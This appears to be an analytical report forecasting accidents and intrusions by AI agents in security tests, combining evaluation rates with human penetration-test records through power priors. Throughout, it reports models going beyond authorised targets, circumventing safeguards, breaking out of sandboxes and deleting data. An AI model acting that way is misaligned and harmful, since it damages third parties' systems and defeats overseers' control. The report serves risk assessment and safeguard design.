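Developers also set up situations in which an agent might do harm and count how often it does. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI tested whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

AISI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which went out of scope in 1 of 35 runs, or about 3%. OpenAI's figure is roughly 17 times as high. The tests differed in many ways. For example, OpenAI designed its test to tempt the model, while only some of AISI's runs had prompts that made the task look impossible. Rates from such tests therefore cannot substitute for rates in real work.

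The zero for GPT-6 Astra probably reflects a real improvement, but the failure rates it rules out depend on the number of trials. The true rate could still be about 6% after 50 trials without a failure, or about 0.3% after 1,000. Developers can also train a model against a behaviour once they have a test for it, so the score may improve faster than the model's conduct in situations nobody has thought to test.

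The newer model also did better in other tests. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data, in realistic browsing and office settings. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many serious warnings. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a safeguard in 5% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The simulation measured warnings rather than accidents, so it is better evidence of the difference between the models than of how often either would do damage.

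Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, gave rates of destructive action that differed by a factor of more than 20 depending on the set-up. According to the summary *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, the model failed 0.8% of the time in one test of destructive actions, compared with 25% for the older Opus 4.5. In another test, in which the testers supplied the beginning of the model's output, Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of cases.

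The summary also gives rates from monitoring of the model in use, which involve no artificial temptation. The model circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, but a long test contains many responses. If the rate was just under 0.01% and each response was independent, a run of 1,800 responses would have about a 16% chance of at least one circumvention. Such actions probably cluster in a few bad runs, which would make the share of affected runs smaller. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a published rate is per response, per run or per task before comparing it with other rates.

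### What a forecaster can take from the counts

For a hacking evaluation with open internet access and no safeguards, a range of 1% to 20% per run seems reasonable for out-of-scope actions. The top of the range is close to Mythos 5's rate in AISI's evaluation. The bottom allows for better models and for the fact that AISI published this evaluation because it went badly. An evaluation built around impossible tasks could easily produce a rate above 20%.

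AISI recorded one intrusion in 122 runs under the same conditions, which is compatible with a true rate between 0.02% and 4.5%. Anthropic's count gives a rate in that range if between about 0.1% and 20% of its runs had an open connection. The evidence doesn't support a starting range much narrower than 0.1% to 4%.

The only available rate for evaluations that are supposed to be sealed is Anthropic's few in 100,000, which covers its evaluations before July 2026. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check the isolation before each evaluation and to confirm that every task has a solution, which should lower the rate. But when it scanned recent internal evaluations in August, it still found configuration errors that models had made use of, although none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

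Accidental damage is rarer in these counts than intrusion. The clearest case from the evaluations is the user account that Opus 4.7 deleted. AISI found no damage in its runs, which gives an upper limit of about 2.4% per run. But the agents in both sets of runs spent nearly all their time attacking simulated machines, whose loss does no real harm. An agent on a client's working network could cause an outage with almost any action, and nobody has published a count of how often that happens.

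## Combining the two records in a forecast

How much a past human test should count depends on what caused the accident. The table divides each cause into a part with useful human evidence and a part with much less. A transfer weight of 0.1 means ten human tests count as much as one agent test. The weights are judgments, since nobody has measured them.

| Cause | Better-known part | Weight | Less-known part | Weight |
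|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile equipment | Crashes during a standard scan | 0.8 | Crashes from probes an agent writes itself | 0.2 |
| Disruption of live services | Lockouts, overloads and crashes from known exploits | 0.6 | Deleted or altered data | 0.2 |
| Wrong target | How often a test leaves a path to someone else's system | 0.7 | Whether the tester takes it | 0.1 |
| Uncontrolled spread | How fast copies multiply after release | 0.8 | How often a tester releases something that copies itself | 0.1 |
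| Continuing despite warning signs | Testers who assume they have permission | 0.1 | Testers who think nothing around them is real | 0 |

A standard scan crashes the same controllers whether a person or an agent starts it, but the human testing record gets a weight below 1 because the tester decides what to scan, and people and agents know different things. An agent has read more equipment manuals than any person could, but experienced human testers remember which devices have failed during their tests. Much of that knowledge is never published, so a model cannot have learned it.

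Lockouts and overloads happen the same way whether a human tester or an agent causes them. But agents work faster, and often with nobody watching, so a mistake can continue all night. Speed matters even more for deleted data. An agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, and human testers rarely issue an irreversible command so soon after thinking of it.

People still draw up the target lists and connect the machines, so they will probably leave paths open about as often as before. However, evaluators run one set-up many times, so a mistake in a shared template can expose hundreds of runs, whereas a human tester's mistyped address range usually affects one client.

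The second weight for uncontrolled spread is low because people built their self-copying programs on purpose. The last row has the lowest weights because human testers can phone the client and know that the internet is real.

### Could agents do less damage than people?

A low weight does not imply that agents are more dangerous than human testers. People get tired, mistype addresses and forget that the client asked them to leave one server alone. Software can limit an agent to an exact number of login attempts and log every command, which helps staff trace an outage. A developer who corrects a fault in a model can update every copy at once, whereas human testers have to learn from one another's mistakes.

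Newer models already do better in some tests, as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's. Agents may also prevent damage by finding flaws before criminals do. Epoch AI thinks the most capable models have so far mainly helped security, citing a large increase in serious flaws disclosed and patched. It thinks this is probably because few people have access to the models, and warns that this could change if their abilities spread or agents attack on their own. These security benefits matter when deciding whether to run a test, but they don't lower the chance that the test breaks something.

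The missing evidence is a count of accidents on live networks. Even if the human accident rate were only 0.1% per test, about 3,000 independent agent tests without an accident would be good evidence that agents are no worse. At 10,000 tests a year, agents would reach that number in under four months, so the optimists could support their case quickly if testing firms published complete counts.

### Discounting past data

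Statisticians often have old data that are only partly relevant to a new question. One way to use such data is the power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced in 2000. Medical researchers use it to learn from an earlier trial while giving each of its patients less weight than a patient in the new one.

Let x₀ be the number of accidents in n₀ human tests, x the number in n agent tests, and p the agents' true accident rate. If the human tests were fully relevant, the probability of their results would be proportional to

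p^(x₀) × (1 − p)^(n₀ − x₀).

The power prior raises this expression to the power w, the transfer weight. The effect is to replace x₀ with w·x₀ and n₀ with w·n₀, so at a weight of 0.1, a thousand human tests count as a hundred. The forecaster then adds the agent tests at full weight, along with half an accident in one imaginary test. This small addition is a standard starting assumption, and it keeps the estimate above zero when nobody has seen an accident yet. The average of the resulting distribution is

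estimate = (0.5 + w·x₀ + x) / (1 + w·n₀ + n).

In this invented example, human testers have caused 2 accidents in 1,000 tests and agents have caused 3 in 100. The last column assumes that agents do 10,000 tests a year.

| Weight w | Calculation | Estimated rate | 95% range | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 / 1,101 | 0.5% | 0.2% to 1.0% | about 50 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 / 201 | 1.8% | 0.5% to 4.1% | about 184 |
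| 0 | 3.5 / 101 | 3.5% | 0.9% to 7.8% | about 347 |

The choice of weight changes the forecast sevenfold, and the ranges are only right if the weight is.

A forecaster can check whether the two records are compatible. If agents had the humans' accident rate of 0.2%, the chance of three or more accidents in 100 tests would be about 0.1%. Even at 0.7%, close to the highest rate consistent with 2 accidents in 1,000 tests, the chance is about 3%. A weight of 1 would therefore average two groups that evidently differ. But a forecaster who sets the weight after seeing the agents' results can pick the one that gives the answer they want. Setting the weight beforehand, based on the causes of the accidents, and publishing the forecast for other weights as well is safer.

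The formula can't represent a belief that agents are twice as accident-prone as people. Lowering w only makes the human data count for less. Someone with good reason to expect a doubled rate would need to double the human rate before discounting it.

The records of older models should also get less weight. Suppose the newest model has done 20 tests without an accident, its predecessor had 3 accidents in 100 tests, and the human record is unchanged. With weights of 0.3 for the predecessor and 0.1 for people, the estimate is (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.9 + 0) / (1 + 100 + 30 + 20), or about 1.1%.

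The weight given to human tests matters less as agent tests accumulate. After 10,000 agent tests with 300 accidents, the estimated accident rate would be 2.7% with a weight of 1 and 3.0% with a weight of 0.

### Separate weights for separate steps

Giving the human record a single weight for the whole accident wastes information when that record is a good guide to one step and a poor guide to the next. An intrusion, for example, requires an open path and a tester who takes it. In another invented example, 20 of 1,000 human tests had an open path, and the tester took it in one of those 20. Of 100 agent tests, 3 had an open path, and the agent took it in one of those 3.

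With the table's weight of 0.7, the estimated chance of an open path is 17.5/801, or 2.2%. With a weight of 0.1, the estimated chance that an agent takes an open path is 1.6/6, or 27%. Multiplying the two gives an intrusion rate of about 0.6%. Applying a single weight to the intrusions instead would give 0.3% at a weight of 0.7 and 0.8% at 0.1.

The 27% is the weak part of the calculation because it is based on the equivalent of only six cases, one of which is the formula's imaginary test. Evaluators could improve the estimate with little effort by replaying the moment of choice in a simulation, as Anthropic did, though replays of one transcript are not independent cases either.

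### Runs that share a fault

Agent runs often come in batches that share the same model, prompt and network, so 100 runs may provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent ones. The correction for repeated tests of one client also works here if each batch is treated as a client.

If the 100 agent tests in the main example came in five batches of 20, with a correlation of 0.2 within each batch, they would count as about 21 independent tests, and the three accidents would count as about 0.6. At a weight of 0.1, the estimate would fall from 1.8% to 1.1%, because the agents' bad results would count for less. Human tests can also be correlated. If the 1,000 human tests covered 100 clients, with ten tests each and a correlation of 0.3 within each client, they would count as about 270 independent tests. With both corrections, the estimate would rise to 2.4%. Correcting only one record therefore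 pulls the forecast towards the other.

Shared faults also make the number of accidents vary more from year to year. An average of 184 accidents a year could mean roughly 184 every year, or none in nine years out of ten and 1,840 in the tenth, after a developer releases a faulty version that every testing firm adopts. A firm deciding how much insurance to buy needs to know which is more likely, and it can't tell from the average.

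### More tests and better safeguards

The expected number of accidents is the accident rate per test multiplied by the number of tests, and agents could greatly increase the number of tests. Ordinary penetration tests take people weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs against AISI's simulated network had a median cost of $168, so $10,000 would pay for 59 attempts.

Total damage can rise even as each test becomes safer. If safeguards cut the accident rate from 1.84% to 0.5% while the number of tests grows from 10,000 to 100,000 a year, accidents rise from 184 to 500 a year. The total falls only if the rate shrinks by a larger factor than the number of tests grows. Some agent tests will replace human ones, so calculating the net change means subtracting the accidents that people would have caused. Replacing 10,000 human tests a year at a rate of 0.2% would remove only 20 accidents a year.

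A safeguard lowers the rate only for the accidents it addresses. Suppose half of the 184 accidents involve the wrong target, and a network block prevents 90% of those. Wrong-target accidents fall from 92 to about 9. The other 92 happen inside the permitted scope, where the block has no effect, so the total falls by 45%, to about 101.

Monitoring has similar limits. OpenAI plans to watch its most capable unreleased models more closely and aims to alert its safety teams within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). Such an alert could have interrupted AISI's worst sequence, which lasted 34.5 hours, but it would have come far too late for PocketOS.

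The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. ASD's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) advises giving agents limited permissions and short-lived credentials, and testing the emergency shutdown. Short-lived credentials limit the damage an agent can do if it goes wrong late in a long run, but only the damage it does with credentials that the evaluators issued. In July, ASD (2026) had advised organisations to give agents more autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature. If firms follow this advice, early accident rates will come from closely supervised agents and may underestimate the rates for later, more autonomous ones.

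Forecasters need to apply a separate discount to rates recorded before a major change in safeguards. AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations after the July incident, and has since tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and changed the design of its tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation work. Its rate of 10 in 122 runs comes from a set-up it no longer uses.

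### Should hacking tests connect to the internet?

Technology firms have kept their sandboxes offline for a generation so that the software inside could not harm anyone. Some specialists, including Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, now suggest that certain models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. Lahav told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Claims Journal, that measuring a model's abilities means getting as close as possible to the actual threat. A sealed test could underestimate a model, and the developer might then release it with too few safeguards. This is a serious argument, although Irregular sells such tests and has an interest in which practices the industry accepts.

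By the summer of 2026, models were already being tested on the internet, deliberately or by accident. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, thinks this means "we can't put this genie back in the box", but the fact that some tests have already reached the internet is a poor reason to connect more of them.

The main objection is that the risk falls on the owners of other systems on the internet, who, unlike a penetration tester's client, have not agreed to the test. It seems reasonable to estimate that 0.1% to 4% of hacking runs with open access and no safeguards would include an intrusion, or 1 to 40 runs in every 1,000. Anthropic's rate was about 0.04 in every 1,000, but its evaluations were mostly supposed to be sealed, and the models and tasks also differed.

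Many tests could be realistic without full internet access. Evaluators can supply tools from a stored copy, and if an exercise needs live websites, they can put their own sites online and block everything else. AISI is now building finer network controls into its simulated networks, and its staff must justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

Sealing a test does not always work, since OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment before they attacked Hugging Face. Willison quotes an essay in which the cryptographer Matthew Green asks whether sandboxing is enough to contain rogue agents. Open access would still remove a barrier that stops many agents, so it is hard to justify except for a few tests that cannot work without it, and only while someone is watching who can stop them immediately.

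### Rare, very large losses

A count of accidents gives a locked account the same weight as a stopped pipeline. Forecasting the cost also requires the distribution of losses, and the average loss may depend on accidents that nobody has seen yet.

The Pareto distribution is a simple model for heavy-tailed losses. The chance that a loss exceeds s is (m/s)^α, where m is the smallest loss that counts and α determines how quickly large losses become rare. The average loss is α·m/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. The table uses an invented minimum loss of $10,000.

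| α | Median loss | Average loss | Accidents costing over $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $14,000 | $20,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1.2 | $18,000 | $60,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1.1 | $19,000 | $110,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The typical accident costs about the same in every row, but the average differs more than fivefold. The right row would be hard to identify from past accidents, because even with an α of 1.2, a record of 100 accidents would have about a 97% chance of containing none above $10 million.

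More testing makes losses above $10 million more likely. With an α of 1.2 and 184 accidents a year, the chance of at least one such loss in a year is about 5%, and with ten times as many accidents it is about 37%.

Accidents caused by human testers are a fairly good guide to the damage from breaking one particular system, because a factory loses the same production whoever stops it. They could be a poor guide to the largest losses, because some owners have kept testers away from their most dangerous equipment, and because copies of one agent could break far more systems in a day than a human team.

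### Published forecasts and insurers' views

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of accidental damage by AI agents in security tests. The closest forecasts are about intrusions. In October 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 95% chance that an AI system would be reported to have independently gained unauthorised access to another computer system before 2033. Two months later, with only three weeks of the year left, 29 forecasters in Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) gave a 5% chance of this happening before 2025. It did not happen.

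In a differently worded Metaculus question, *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), 14 forecasters gave a median date of July 2028 and a one-in-four chance of an event before 30 January 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's machine in January 2026. If the question covers intrusions during evaluations, this one came earlier than most of the forecasters expected. One early event is weak evidence that they forecast badly, and none of these questions was about damage.

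Gartner's *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026) predicts such a shutdown by 2028. The prediction is about AI in systems that control physical equipment, so an accident unrelated to security testing could fulfil it. Gartner also states the prediction as a certainty, which makes it hard to use in a calculation.

Other forecasts cover much larger disasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard that combines the forecasts of four AI models. The combined forecast is a 0.47% chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030. The dashboard also covers total harm from cyber incidents and from misaligned AI, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. That dollar figure is more than four million times the value of the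 silicon wafers destroyed in Duggan's chip-factory story. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts and members of the public considered a smaller AI harm event and financial losses from cybercrime, but neither question isolates accidents during tests.

Insurers have begun to react, but no loss estimate for such accidents seems to be public. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a warning from Lockton, an insurance broker, that transactions by autonomous agents could change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) notes that cyber insurers have spent years defining what counts as a hack. Agents make that harder. If a company's own agent uses a valid password to delete its data, a policy that covers break-ins might not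 pay. Insurers usually set prices from past claims, so they have the same shortage of data as everyone else.

### For and against using the human record

Supporters of using the human record can point out that agents will test much the same networks as people do, and that these networks still have the old controllers, forgotten connections and shared passwords that caused many of the human accidents. Critics reply that most of the agents' known intrusions happened in artificial exercises and that some had causes with no human equivalent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports signs that the Hugging Face attack involved goal misgeneralization, in which a system pursues a goal its trainers did not intend. The critics are right about cases with no human equivalent, which should be forecast separately, with the human record given a weight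 of zero. The human record still applies to accidents that don't depend on the agent's goals, such as a controller crashing under an ordinary scan.

The agent record also has gaps. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, noted in Fortune (2026) that the public knows about the Hugging Face attack only because both companies chose to disclose it. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a research scientist at the security firm SentinelOne, told Bloomberg that there may be unknown victims. A forecaster who drops the human data because of under-reporting would have to drop much of the agent data too.

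Forecasters have to choose a transfer weight, even though any value is a guess. Ignoring the human record sets the weight to 0 and pooling the two records sets it to 1, and both are harder to defend than most values in between.

A more damaging objection is that the power prior needs counts, and nobody has published x₀ or n₀ for ordinary penetration tests. The best available substitute is a judgment that between 0.1% and 3% of tests cause a noticeable disruption. A forecaster can turn that range into counts by treating it as a 95% interval, which is roughly what 1.25 accidents in 170 tests would produce once the formula adds its half accident. Decades of human testing therefore provide only as much information as about 170 well-recorded tests, or 17 at a weight of 0.1.

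No comparable count exists for agents on clients' networks, so x and n are both zero for now. With a weight of 0.5, the formula gives a 1.3% chance that an agent's test disrupts a client's network, with a range of 0.05% to 4.5%. With a weight of 0.1, it gives 3.5%, with a range of 0.01% to 15%. The second estimate is higher mainly because the imaginary half accident has more influence when there is less data, so the width of the range is more informative than the 3.5%. New data would soon remove most of the difference between the estimates. If testing firms published results from 300 independent agent tests, including three disruptions, the two weights would give 1.07% and 1.14%.
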